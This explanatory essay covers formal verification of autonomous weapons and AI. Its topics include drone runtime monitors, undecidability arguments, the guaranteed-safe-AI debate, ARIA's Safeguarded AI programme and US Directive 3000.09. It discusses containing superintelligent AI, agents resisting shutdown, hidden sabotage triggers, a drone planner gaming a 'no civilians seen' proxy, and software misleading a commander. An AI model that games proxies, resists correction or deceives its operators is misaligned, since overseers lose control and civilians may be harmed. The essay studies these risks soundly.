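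A monitor has to act early enough for its safe action to work. Suppose that a drone must not leave a certain area, and that the monitor's safe action is a hard turn. To stay inside, it has to begin the turn at a distance from the boundary of at least

v × s + v²/(g × tan φ) + p

where v is the drone's speed, s is the monitor's reaction time, g is the acceleration of gravity, φ is the angle at which the drone banks, and p is the error in its position. At 50 metres per second, with a reaction time of one second, a bank of 45 degrees and a position error of 20 metres, this comes to about 325 metres. If the monitor always takes over by then, the drone stays inside whatever the network proposes. A tailwind of 10 metres per second would add another 90 metres, so the proof also needs a stated limit on the wind.

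A weapon's monitor could enforce several limits, each of which depends on something the drone can measure or count:

| Limit | What the monitor checks | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The drone and its aim point are inside the boundary | An accurate position |
| Time | The permission to attack has not expired | A clock that the enemy cannot set back |
| Ammunition | The drone has made fewer attacks than its limit | A counter that survives a restart |
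| Authorisation | The commander has signed for this target | A secret key and correct checking code |

Monitors can limit a whole group without any radio contact. If eight drones may make no more than 25 attacks between them, each drone's monitor can allow it three. The group then makes at most 24 attacks, even if the enemy jams every link and all eight planning programs work against the commander. The disadvantage is that a drone that finds four targets can attack only three of them, even if another drone has found none.

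No such check can establish that the target is the right one. A monitor could use a second neural network to check the first one's identification, which would prevent some mistakes. But the second network is also unverified, and if both were trained on similar pictures, the luggage box on the bus may well cause both to make the same mistake.

The monitor can do more if a person has already chosen the target. If a commander authorises an attack on a map position, and not on "a launcher", the monitor can compare that position with the aim point. An engineer can then prove that the drone never releases a weapon aimed more than 20 metres from the authorised position, provided its navigation is accurate. This works well for a bridge but not for a launcher that can drive away, and such mobile targets are a reason armed forces want autonomous weapons.

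## The undecidability argument against verified weapons

A theorem from 1936 shows that no program can predict the behaviour of all other programs, which seems to limit what formal verification can guarantee. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) applies the theorem to weapons and concludes that an autonomous weapon cannot always act morally, even when one option is clearly right and the weapon has all the information it needs to find it.

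The mathematics behind the undecidability argument is correct, but it concerns a checker that has to judge every possible program, while a weapon's designer only has to prove something about one program.

### The engineer and the railway switch

Englert and colleagues work through four versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must decide how to act as a runaway trolley heads towards people. In the first three, the decision-maker can't determine the right choice because both options are bad, somebody may change their mind, or a fact is hidden. The fourth removes these obstacles. A villain who says she has reformed writes the control software for a railway switch and hands over all the source code. A robot guard must decide whether to let her go. It should release her if no input, such as a particular date or sequence of signals, would make the software send a train onto a track where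 people are working, and otherwise keep her in custody.

The code determines the right answer, but no program can give that answer for every piece of software she might hand over. The paper makes no claim about whether a human guard would do better.

### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever. The halting problem is to tell which, given any program and its input. Running the program is only half a solution, because a program that has not stopped after a year may stop a second later. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the problem is undecidable, which means that no program can answer correctly in every case. The proof is short:

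1. Suppose a checker exists that takes any program and any input, and always answers correctly whether the program stops.
2. Use it to build a new program, called Contrary. Contrary receives the code of some program and asks the checker what that program would do if given its own code as input.
3. If the checker answers "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the checker answers "runs forever", Contrary stops.
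4. Now give Contrary its own code. If the checker answers that Contrary stops, it runs forever. If the checker answers that it runs forever, it stops.

The checker is wrong either way, so a checker that is always right cannot exist. Any real checker must give a wrong answer, or no answer, in infinitely many cases.

### Proposition 10

A weapons inspector cares less about endless loops than about whether a particular instruction, such as "release the weapon", can ever run. In the hardest version of the story, the villain also promises that her software runs in linear time, so doubling the length of the input at most roughly doubles the running time. This rules out endless loops, so the halting problem may seem irrelevant.

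Proposition 10 of the paper shows that the promise does not help. No program can decide, for every linear-time program, whether some input makes it reach a given instruction. The proof turns any halting question into a question of this kind. Take any program B and any input y for it, and build the following weapon software (the paper has a marked line of code where this version has a weapon release):

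1. The software contains a copy of B and y.
2. It receives a message, ignores the content and counts the length, n bits.
3. It simulates B on y for n steps.
4. If B stops within those n steps, the software releases the weapon.
5. If B has not stopped by then, the software ends without doing anything.

The software satisfies the promise because it never simulates more steps than the message has bits. If B stops after 5,000 steps, every message of at least 5,000 bits releases the weapon, and shorter messages do not. If B never stops, no message releases the weapon. A checker that could always determine whether such software can release its weapon would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

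The promise limits how long each run takes, but not how many different messages there are. An inspector can test any message and soon see the result, but finding any number of messages harmless doesn't prove that a longer one is harmless.

### The military examples

In one of the paper's examples, a defence ministry orders networked weapons with no manual mode. Many of the components come from a single foreign company, so the ministry wants to check all the embedded software for sabotage. Proposition 10 means that no method of checking will always work. Hidden functions are a realistic worry, and one example in the paper is German government spyware with dormant code that would have violated the constitution if activated.

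In the other main example, set in the future, terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving convoys and caused crashes that killed hundreds. The army sends drones to land on suspicious vehicles and inspect their autopilots. A drone must use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious. Proposition 10 implies that the drone will sometimes fail to determine this correctly.

The words "if, and only if" make this task impossible. Suppose the army instead let a drone attack only after it had found an input that would make the convoy crash. The drone would then never mistake sound software for malicious software. A long enough search would find such an input if one existed, but some malicious convoys would get away in the meantime. Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that this imbalance is general. For a rule of the form "never do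 this", a checker can eventually confirm every violation, but no checker can clear every safe program. People can therefore choose which kind of mistake to avoid.

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, applies the halting problem to the weapon's own decisions, using the example of a military drone that may never finish deciding what to do. This problem is easier to deal with, because engineers can add a timer that makes the drone hold fire if it has not decided within a second. The timer prevents the drone from getting stuck, although holding fire may be the wrong choice.

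### Which systems each theorem covers

Three other papers use the same technique of tying bad behaviour to whether some program stops: *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025).

| Paper | What no program can always decide | Systems covered |
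|---|---|---|
| Englert and colleagues | Whether some input makes a program reach a given instruction | All linear-time programs, with inputs of any length |
| Alfonseca and colleagues | Whether a program will harm people, given the state of the world | All programs and inputs, and by extension superintelligent machines |
| Li and colleagues | Whether a system will keep its assigned goal forever | Any class that includes, for every program, a system that simulates it and changes goal if it stops |
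| Nayebi | Whether an agent will ever resist shutdown or correction | All agents in all environments, including agents that hackers have altered |

Alfonseca and colleagues go furthest beyond what their theorem proves. They imagine a program that runs another program and harms people if that program halts. Predicting the harm would require solving the halting problem. They then assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program, and conclude that nobody can compute how to contain such a machine.

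But their definition of containment is very demanding. The controls must block the machine whenever it would do harm and let it act otherwise, which again requires a perfect verdict. Controls that also block some harmless actions do not count, though they may be good enough for a weapon. The seL4 proofs held for DARPA's quadcopter whatever program its Linux system ran, so nobody had to predict what Linux would do. (Such a proof would not stop a superintelligent machine from talking an operator into helping it.)

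Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted programs as an answer because a machine that is supposed to help with epidemics or climate change needs to be general. This objection is reasonable for such a machine, but a component that only checks a commander's signature can do its job as a simple, restricted program.

Li and colleagues are more careful about scope. Their theorem covers systems with unlimited memory and running time, and they point out that simulation can check any fixed number of steps. They exclude restricted classes of system from the theorem, as well as checkers that may decline to answer. Because nobody can certify every system in advance, they want checks during operation, at points where trusted information enters from outside.

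They also prove a result that matters more for weapons. If two situations leave identical internal records, no monitor that reads only those records can distinguish them, however powerful it is. A drone whose camera cannot distinguish a bus from a missile launcher has this problem, and a simpler program would not solve it.

### A designer can choose a program that is provable

The theorems show that every checker fails on some program, but not that every checker fails on the same program, let alone on every useful weapon program. A short induction proves that the repaired toy weapon never fires without authorisation, even though it can run forever on any sequence of events. Engineers also designed the seL4 kernel, a much larger program, so that they could prove it correct.

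Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) develop this reply for AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that nobody can check arbitrary systems, and propose building systems only from proven parts, joined in ways that preserve the proven property. They also want every system to be guaranteed to stop, which the toy weapon shows is stricter than necessary.

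Melo and colleagues' simplest design is a runtime monitor that replaces any output it rejects with a safe default. They concede that the hard part is defining which outputs it should reject.

A filter can also judge whole programs before they run. The Linux operating system's eBPF verifier admits extensions to the kernel only if it can prove them safe. As Pérez-Acle explains, this does not contradict the theorems, because the verifier also rejects some safe programs. Such a filter might reject a safe-looking program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and fires a weapon if it finds one. A weapons designer has no reason to write this program, which is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

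The Patriot battery at Dhahran received its corrected program a day too late, and a rule that every update needs a proof could cause similar delays to urgent fixes. An armed force would need a way to handle emergencies or to prove small changes quickly.

Programs that are hard to judge may also be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle ran 2.2 million short random programs, and about 1.6 percent performed a forbidden operation. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed about 30 percent of those that did, while a 128-step test missed none at any program length. Random programs of at most 24 instructions are nothing like weapon software, so the percentages mean little for real weapons. But they fit the idea that the theorems matter most when the software's author is trying to defeat the checker.

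### Finite memory helps only in principle

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no weapon has. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it runs without new input, it must repeat a state within that many steps, and from then on it goes round the same loop. An inspector could therefore run it for 2ᵐ steps and know everything it will ever do. If new inputs keep arriving, the inspector can still follow every possible input from every state. The question is decidable, but the numbers are hopeless even for 1,000 bits, which is only 125 bytes:

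2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹

A computer that had examined a billion billion states every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10³⁵ of them.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Melo, Máximo and colleagues, suggests a practical limit of about 2⁸⁰ steps, which would take the same imaginary computer two weeks.

Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about what programs do within a time limit must, for some short programs, take roughly as long as the limit itself. The proof uses a program much like Contrary, which runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. In a simulation, Pérez-Acle wrote such a program against each of eight checkers. The seven that took shortcuts were wrong every time, and the one that ran the program for the full period was right.

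But these are worst cases, and the number of states is a poor guide to how hard a particular program is to verify. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's checker handled far more than 2⁸⁰ states, and a proof by induction does not list states. Whether the program has a regular structure matters more, and its designer can control that.

Nayebi argues that a randomised procedure can efficiently check whether an agent stays safe over a limited number of steps. That seems too optimistic for software from an untrusted supplier, because a saboteur could design it to pass the check. If a drone attacks without permission only after one particular 100-bit signal, there are about 10³⁰ possible signals, and random trials would almost certainly miss the one that triggers the attack.

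*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that finite memory does not remove the obstacles to verification. Checking a single finite system can take impossibly long, and no algorithm can decide whether a property holds across all finite systems. No algorithm can always predict whether a system that rewrites itself will still be safe after its next change, either.

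All of this applies to a general method, but a navy that buys one model of drone does not need a guarantee for every possible computer. Software that rewrites itself is a more serious problem, because armed forces may want drones that learn during a war. A proof about the component that guards the weapon would still hold after such changes only if the planning software could not alter that component.

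### Software that comes with a proof

Checking a proof is routine, even when finding it is very hard. Englert and colleagues rely on this difference in their recommendations. They would prefer that nobody develop autonomous weapons, but if such weapons exist, they want producers to need official approval for each type. To get it, a producer would have to supply a specification, the software, and a machine-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. They cite the halting problem as a reason to make formal verification compulsory, not as an argument against it.

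The rule leaves the hard work of finding a proof to the producer, who knows why the program is supposed to work and can change it if the proof fails. The buyer runs a proof checker and rejects anything that does not pass. The buyer must also read the specification, confirm that the weapon runs the software that the proof covers, and decide whether the proof's assumptions hold in war.

Englert and colleagues also foresee a government using their theorem as an excuse after its weapons commit a war crime, calling the crime "an unfortunate yet *provably* unavoidable exception". The excuse would be false, because undecidability does not force anyone to deploy a particular program. A government that deployed one without a proof would have chosen to take the risk.

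### Software that comes without a proof

The undecidability argument still applies to anyone who receives arbitrary software without a proof. The ministry with the foreign components has no general method for determining whether they are safe, even with all the source code. The same is true of an ally asked to connect its drones to another country's command program. They may find a single input that causes a fault, which is enough to show that the software is unsafe, or they may prove that a straightforward program is safe. But a supplier who wants to hide a trigger can write the code so that a proof attempt fails, and the recipient cannot tell from the failure whether a trigger exists.

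A buyer in this position can still demand a proof, refuse the software, or put its own proved component between the software and the weapon. A supplier might refuse to provide a proof because it would expose the code. Nayebi suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which would reveal only whether the system had passed, but they would cover only a limited number of steps. A treaty inspector has fewer options, because the weapons belong to somebody else and will stay in service whether or not the inspector can clear them.

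## The dispute over provable guarantees for AI systems

Despite the undecidability theorems, a weapons designer can choose a program simple enough to prove correct. Researchers disagree about how much such a proof can guarantee once the system acts in the physical world. Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" want the developers of dangerous systems to supply mathematical guarantees of safety. Critics answer that a proof covers only a description of the world, which may be wrong.

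### The case for proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only way to control artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly any task. Because proofs are easy to check, people can let an untrusted AI write them. Tegmark and Omohundro cite one proof checker that has only 300 lines of code. However intelligent the AI is, it cannot make a correct checker accept a false theorem.

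They would put such checkers inside dangerous machines, including military drones. Their "provable contract" is secure hardware that allows an action only after checking that it meets a formal specification. The hardware could use satellite navigation to keep a machine within an area. It could also require a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens, which would work like the expiring permission to attack.

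Their argument that only proof will do relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every world that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a system's safety has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a clever enough enemy may find. But the theorem implies only that safety fails in some world that fits the axioms, which may not be the real one. For example, if the axioms for a drone leave out that its battery lasts an hour, nobody can prove from them that it stays within 200 km of its launch point, even if it could never fly that far. A failed proof is a useful warning, but it may only mean that the axioms describe the drone incompletely.

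*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a more modest case. Tegmark and Omohundro are among its 17 authors, but it presents guarantees as one of a range of safety methods. It argues that testing cannot give enough confidence where people are trying to break a system. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper also notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison supports theory in general more than it supports proof in war, because bridges do not usually face an adversary looking for their weak points.

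### The three parts, built for a group of drones

A guarantee of this kind needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification within the world model, either with a proof or with an upper limit on the chance of failure.

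Suppose twenty drones must stay inside an area and fire only when authorised. Each drone has a runtime monitor for the boundary and a small component that checks the commander's signature before the drone releases a weapon.

| Part | Stay inside the area | Fire only when authorised |
|---|---|---|
| World model | How fast the drone flies and turns, wind of up to 10 metres per second from any direction, a position error of up to 20 metres | An enemy who can block, delay, repeat or invent messages but cannot forge the commander's signature |
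| Specification | □(inside the area) | □(release(x) → valid authorisation for x) |
| Verifier | Proves that the monitor always turns the drone back in time | Proves that the component never releases a weapon without a valid signature, whatever the planning software requests |

The world model allows any wind up to the limit, including one that changes direction mid-turn, instead of predicting the wind. The verifier has to show that the drone stays inside the boundary in all of these winds. The drone in the earlier monitor example, which flies at 50 metres per second and banks at 45 degrees, has to begin its turn about 420 metres from the boundary.

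The choice of model can expose a mistake in the design. If the designer had assumed still air, a verifier could have proved that a drone that turns and then circles would stay inside the boundary for ever. In a wind of 10 metres per second, a circling drone drifts 600 metres a minute and soon crosses it. Once the model includes wind, the proof fails, and the designer has to make the drone fly back towards the centre.

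The firing rule depends on far fewer assumptions about the world, since a signature check works the same way in any weather. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, which has no model, to level 5, which needs none because the specification holds in every possible world. The firing rule comes close to level 5 if the computer works and the key stays secret. The boundary rule needs a model of flight, and a rule about whom the drones may attack would need a model of people.

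Dalrymple and colleagues also plan for conditions outside the model. Their example is a self-driving car that obeys a full set of rules in the situations its designers modelled and a smaller set elsewhere. Monitors detect the change and switch control to a backup system. For the drones, the smaller set might require them to stop firing and fly home. They would need to switch early, because a drone 420 metres from the boundary when a gale arrives may not be able to turn in time.

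*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from within the same research group, describes a way to keep a system safe when its planner is too complicated to verify. Before each move, the software checks whether a backup controller could still bring the system to safety after the next couple of steps. If it could not, the backup takes over immediately. Because the check covers only those few steps, it is much easier than proving that the planner will behave well for a whole mission.

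### A description of the world can be wrong

The reply was largely to Andrew Dickson, whose 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses the example of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that the onboard software would run as they had designed it, but they proved nothing about the landing, and a short circuit could still have stopped the software. Dickson thinks the same limit will apply to AI, and says we should not expect "strong guarantees that drones will never harm people".

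The reply accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model has to be sound rather than exact, meaning that it includes everything that can really happen. A model in which a temperature can take any value below 50 degrees can be sound without predicting the temperature. The limit on wind in the drone example works the same way.

A critic commenting on the reply called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. Such models are difficult to build because they can allow too wide a range of conditions as well as too narrow a one. If the drone's model allowed winds of 60 metres per second, it would be safer to rely on, but the verifier could prove nothing, because a drone that flies at 50 could not hold its position. It is easy to choose a range of winds that avoids both problems, but there may be no such range for the behaviour of people in a town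 under attack.

The same critic argued that runtime monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. That seems unfair as a criticism of the engineering, since the guarantee holds only under stated conditions and the monitor checks them. But the critic has a point about the word "guarantee", because a commander who is told that a system's behaviour is guaranteed is likely to overlook conditions such as a wind limit of 10 metres per second.

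Roman Yampolskiy is more pessimistic. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) says that even if someone built a safe AI system, proving it safe would be impossible. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. This is a weak objection to a proof about drones, because no likely revision would change predictions of how drones turn.

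Another passage in Yampolskiy's paper, which is harder to answer, says that hard guarantees are impossible for adaptive, fallible systems in unpredictable environments. This describes a drone that learns during a war. Dalrymple and colleagues avoid part of the problem by checking the actions an AI proposes, regardless of its internal workings, but this does not help with choosing the right target.

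### Harm, control and unknown starting conditions

An area is easy to specify because it has a boundary, but Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague, and that a measurable substitute for it may fail once an AI starts optimising for the substitute. Suppose engineers define a safe attack as one in which the drone's camera sees no civilians. A planner that scores points for attacks might learn to approach from behind a wall that hides the street. The attack would then count as safe even if there were civilians in the street.

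The published answer is to list the states that a system must not enter in one setting, rather than define harm in general. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that AI could search for surprising behaviour that a draft specification allows, and that other people can read and criticise a written specification. Listing forbidden states works well for rules such as "no release without authorisation", but it leaves out much of what people want from a weapon.

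Control is also hard to specify. A formula can specify that the commander is always able to stop the drones, but control also depends on whether the commander understands the situation. In another comment on the reply, a second critic asked how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI will not exploit it. According to the reply itself, the approach suits neither chatbots nor problems that depend on what individual people do. An orchestrator that discusses a mission with its operator in plain English works like a chatbot, and the outcome depends on what that operator does. A guarantee could cover what the drones do after the commander signs an order, but not whether the software misled the commander into signing it.

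Dickson objects that a proof about the world needs detailed data on initial conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote: even with a perfect knowledge of physics, no one could tell whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. One reply is that a range of values is often enough. The boundary proof, for instance, requires only that the drone be within 20 metres of its measured position.

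Ranges are much less helpful for modeling people. If a building may contain anywhere from zero to fifty civilians, a sound model has to allow for fifty deaths. A rule against killing any civilians would then forbid every attack on a building whose occupants are unknown. This might be the right rule, but an armed force that wanted to attack such buildings would not adopt it.

The two sides have had the same argument about DNA. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that one proposed guarantee would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The reply suggests checking only whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and refusing to make the virus if one might. This would also block some helpful gene therapies. A cautious model's usefulness depends on how many harmless actions it forbids, which researchers can measure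 for a particular machine but cannot settle in general.

Dickson also says that supporters mostly promise failure rates of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the UK's research programme in this area, answered that the specification can itself set an acceptable probability of harm. The reply distinguishes several strengths of guarantee, which for the drones might be:

- A proof that something never happens, such as a release without a signature.
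- A proven upper limit, such as a chance of at most 1 in 10,000 that any drone leaves the area during a mission.
- An estimate that is certain to approach the true risk if a computer runs for long enough. This is the weakest, because the computer may not yet have come across a rare failure when the engineers stop it.

These claims are much narrower than some earlier ones. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that provably safe systems could counteract every risk in a survey of catastrophic AI risks, including automated warfare. The reply promises neither complete safety nor a solution to all AI risk. It recommends the approach for fields that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Few people would say that combat meets those two conditions.

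### Safeguarded AI changes direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test these ideas in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI* says the original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would reduce the risks of other AI systems and provide guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. In April 2025 nine teams received funding to work on safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

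In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA abandoned a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who succeeded him as director, wrote in the May 2026 plan *Safeguarded AI* that the programme had moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for modelling and proof.

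ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. The gatekeeper plan had relied partly on access to the most dangerous AI staying controlled. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that such AI might not become openly available. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. An armed force faces a similar problem, since its own gatekeepers do not limit the enemy's drones.

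By December 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. One earlier team had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of how it works. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

This change removed a round of projects that could have tested Dickson's main objection. It is not evidence that guarantees about physical systems are impossible, because ARIA gave other reasons for it. The new focus is less controversial. Hatfield-Dodds says he is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified software, although he does not think it can replace other work on AI safety.

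Elsewhere, the most visible progress has been in finding proofs, as with Fermat's Last Theorem. Ammann's reading list also includes a 2025 paper on AI models that prove their own answers correct and a 2026 paper on combining stability proofs for separate components. Combining proofs could help with drones, because each drone's proof could rely on an assumption about its neighbours that the neighbours' own proofs establish.

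Dickson had predicted that AI would help more with proofs than with models and specifications. Ammann largely agrees that the models and specifications will remain the difficult part. She writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully.

### The arithmetic of assumptions

Suppose a proof shows that the chance of an unauthorised attack on a mission is at most one in a billion, provided its assumptions hold. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance that they do not. If F stands for a failure and A for the assumptions being true, then

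P(F) = P(F | A) × P(A) + P(F | not A) × P(not A)

where P(F | A) means the chance of F when A is true. The proof does not cover the case where A is false, so a safe bound has to treat failure as certain there:

P(F) ≤ 0.000000001 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01

The total bound is about 1 percent, ten million times higher than the figure in the proof.

| Chance of failure if the assumptions hold | Chance that the assumptions are false | Total bound |
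|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1% | About 1% |
| Zero | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | About 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | About 2 in a million |

A perfect proof would hardly improve the bound in the first row. A proof a thousand times weaker gives a bound ten times better if its assumptions are ten times more reliable. Money spent on testing the navigation system may therefore improve safety more than money spent on a stronger theorem.

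The bound is a worst case. If a false assumption led to an unauthorised attack only one time in ten, the real risk would be about 0.1 percent. But both the one-in-ten figure and the original 1 percent would have to come from tests or experience. Risks from separate assumptions can also add up, so ten assumptions, each with a 0.1 percent chance of being false, can together account for the whole 1 percent.

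Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for repeated use. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system with a proof will meet its specification for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each mission is one step and ε is 1 percent, then for 100 missions this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. This calculation applies to an assumption that can fail on any mission, such as the limit on wind. An assumption about the drones' processor is either true on every mission or false on every mission, so the chance that it is false is still 1 percent after 100 missions.

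### An enemy who chooses the conditions

This arithmetic only covers assumptions that fail by chance, but an enemy can make one false on purpose. Suppose that in peacetime a drone's position error exceeds 20 metres on one flight in 100. If the enemy broadcasts false GPS signals over the battlefield, the error may exceed 20 metres on every flight there, and for all twenty drones at once, so the peacetime figure of 1 percent no longer applies. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that a capable adversary will find any flaw, and this applies to a proof's assumptions as much as to the code.

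They recommend modelling the adversary, as cryptographers do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for people in general: the world model contains a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier checks every one. If E is the set of things the enemy might do and p is the acceptable risk, the guarantee becomes

for every e in E, P(F | e) ≤ p

The bound has to hold for the worst action in E, so the enemy's usual behaviour no longer matters. This works well for the firing rule because everything the enemy can send by radio is a string of bits. E can therefore include every possible message, and the proof has to assume only that the enemy cannot forge a signature.

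It is much harder to list everything an enemy can do to the physical world:

| Assumption | How an enemy could break it | A repair and its cost |
|---|---|---|
| The wind stays below 10 metres per second | It cannot, except by luring the drones out in bad weather | Stay on the ground in strong winds, which limits when the force can fight |
| GPS is accurate to 20 metres | Broadcast false signals | Navigate without GPS, with an error that grows during the flight |
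| The commander's key is secret | Seize or hack the command post | Require two people to sign, which slows every attack |
| The camera shows what is there | Use decoys, paint or smoke | Have a person identify the target, which needs a working link |

Extending the guarantee to cover the loss of GPS can shrink the area in which the drone can fly. Suppose that without GPS the position error grows by up to half a metre every second. After ten minutes it may have grown by 300 metres, so the drone has to turn about 720 metres from the boundary instead of 420. After an hour the drone has to turn more than 2 km from the boundary, which leaves it nowhere to fly if the area is only 4 km wide.

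Much as a jammer can exploit expiring permissions, an enemy can exploit the backup system by making the drones' sensors disagree so that all the drones go home. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the same weakness in hardware that erases its keys or disables itself when someone tampers with it, since an attacker could trigger that response deliberately.

War also makes it harder to check the assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues count public scrutiny as a major benefit of their approach, because regulators and citizens can challenge a written list of assumptions. For a weapon, an enemy could use the same list to work out what to attack, so armed forces would probably keep it secret, and fewer people would be able to spot a mistake in it. The armed forces could still show it to testers they trust, as DARPA did with its hired hackers.

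## What weapons rules ask for: US Directive 3000.09 and the UN talks

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, sets out how armed forces must design and test them and which officials must approve them. It requires extensive testing but no mathematical proof. International rules are much less developed. In November 2026, states ended three years of UN talks without agreeing to negotiate a treaty.

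### The directive and its 2026 update

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023) replaced a 2012 version. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline, so the rules below are from the 2023 version.

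The memorandum gives few details of what should change. It calls for AI that respects the chain of command and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on, so a manufacturer could not keep its own stop switch.

The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets an operator has selected. It leaves out cyber weapons, mines and unarmed vehicles. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised it for not applying to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

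An orchestrator does not fit easily into these categories because it directs weapons without being one, and the directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* warns that autonomy may come to reside mainly in a network of connected platforms, which would make a policy written for individual weapons harder to apply. It would make sense to review an orchestrator as part of every weapon it directs, since how it interprets an order largely determines what they attack.

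### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the United States told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation. US policy has never required a "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out.

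A commander can therefore exercise judgment long before an attack. For example, an officer might confirm that only enemy warships are in a stretch of open sea, then let a drone find and attack ships there for an hour. That could well be appropriate, though the same permission over a city would not be. Engineers cannot prove that a weapon meets such a standard, but they can prove some of the facts the officer relies on, such as that the drone will not attack after the hour is up.

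The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons also depends on what the operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security describes a swarm launched against one such formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive is unclear on whether the swarm may then search for them one by one. If it may, the swarm is still semi-autonomous and needs no special approval. Otherwise, software that keeps searching makes it an autonomous weapon.

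### Limits on time and area

A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. As a formula, this is roughly

□(engage → (within limits ∨ renewed))

where "renewed" is true if the operator has given further input since the weapon went outside its limits. If the link has failed, "renewed" cannot become true, so the weapon must stop when it reaches a limit. The rule then works like a permission that expires.

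However, the directive sets no maximum duration or distance, so a commander may intend a search to last ten hours and cover 200 km. The weapon also relies solely on its own clock and navigation to track time and position, and false GPS signals can make both inaccurate.

The 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from selecting new targets after losing contact. The 2023 version has no separate rule for lost links. Little may have changed in practice, because a weapon designed to choose new targets by itself counts as autonomous under both versions.

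### Testing without proof

In the directive, "verification" has its usual engineering meaning of checking by any suitable method that a system meets its requirements. The directive requires "rigorous" verification of a weapon's hardware and software, and realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". The directive does not require a formal proof for any of this.

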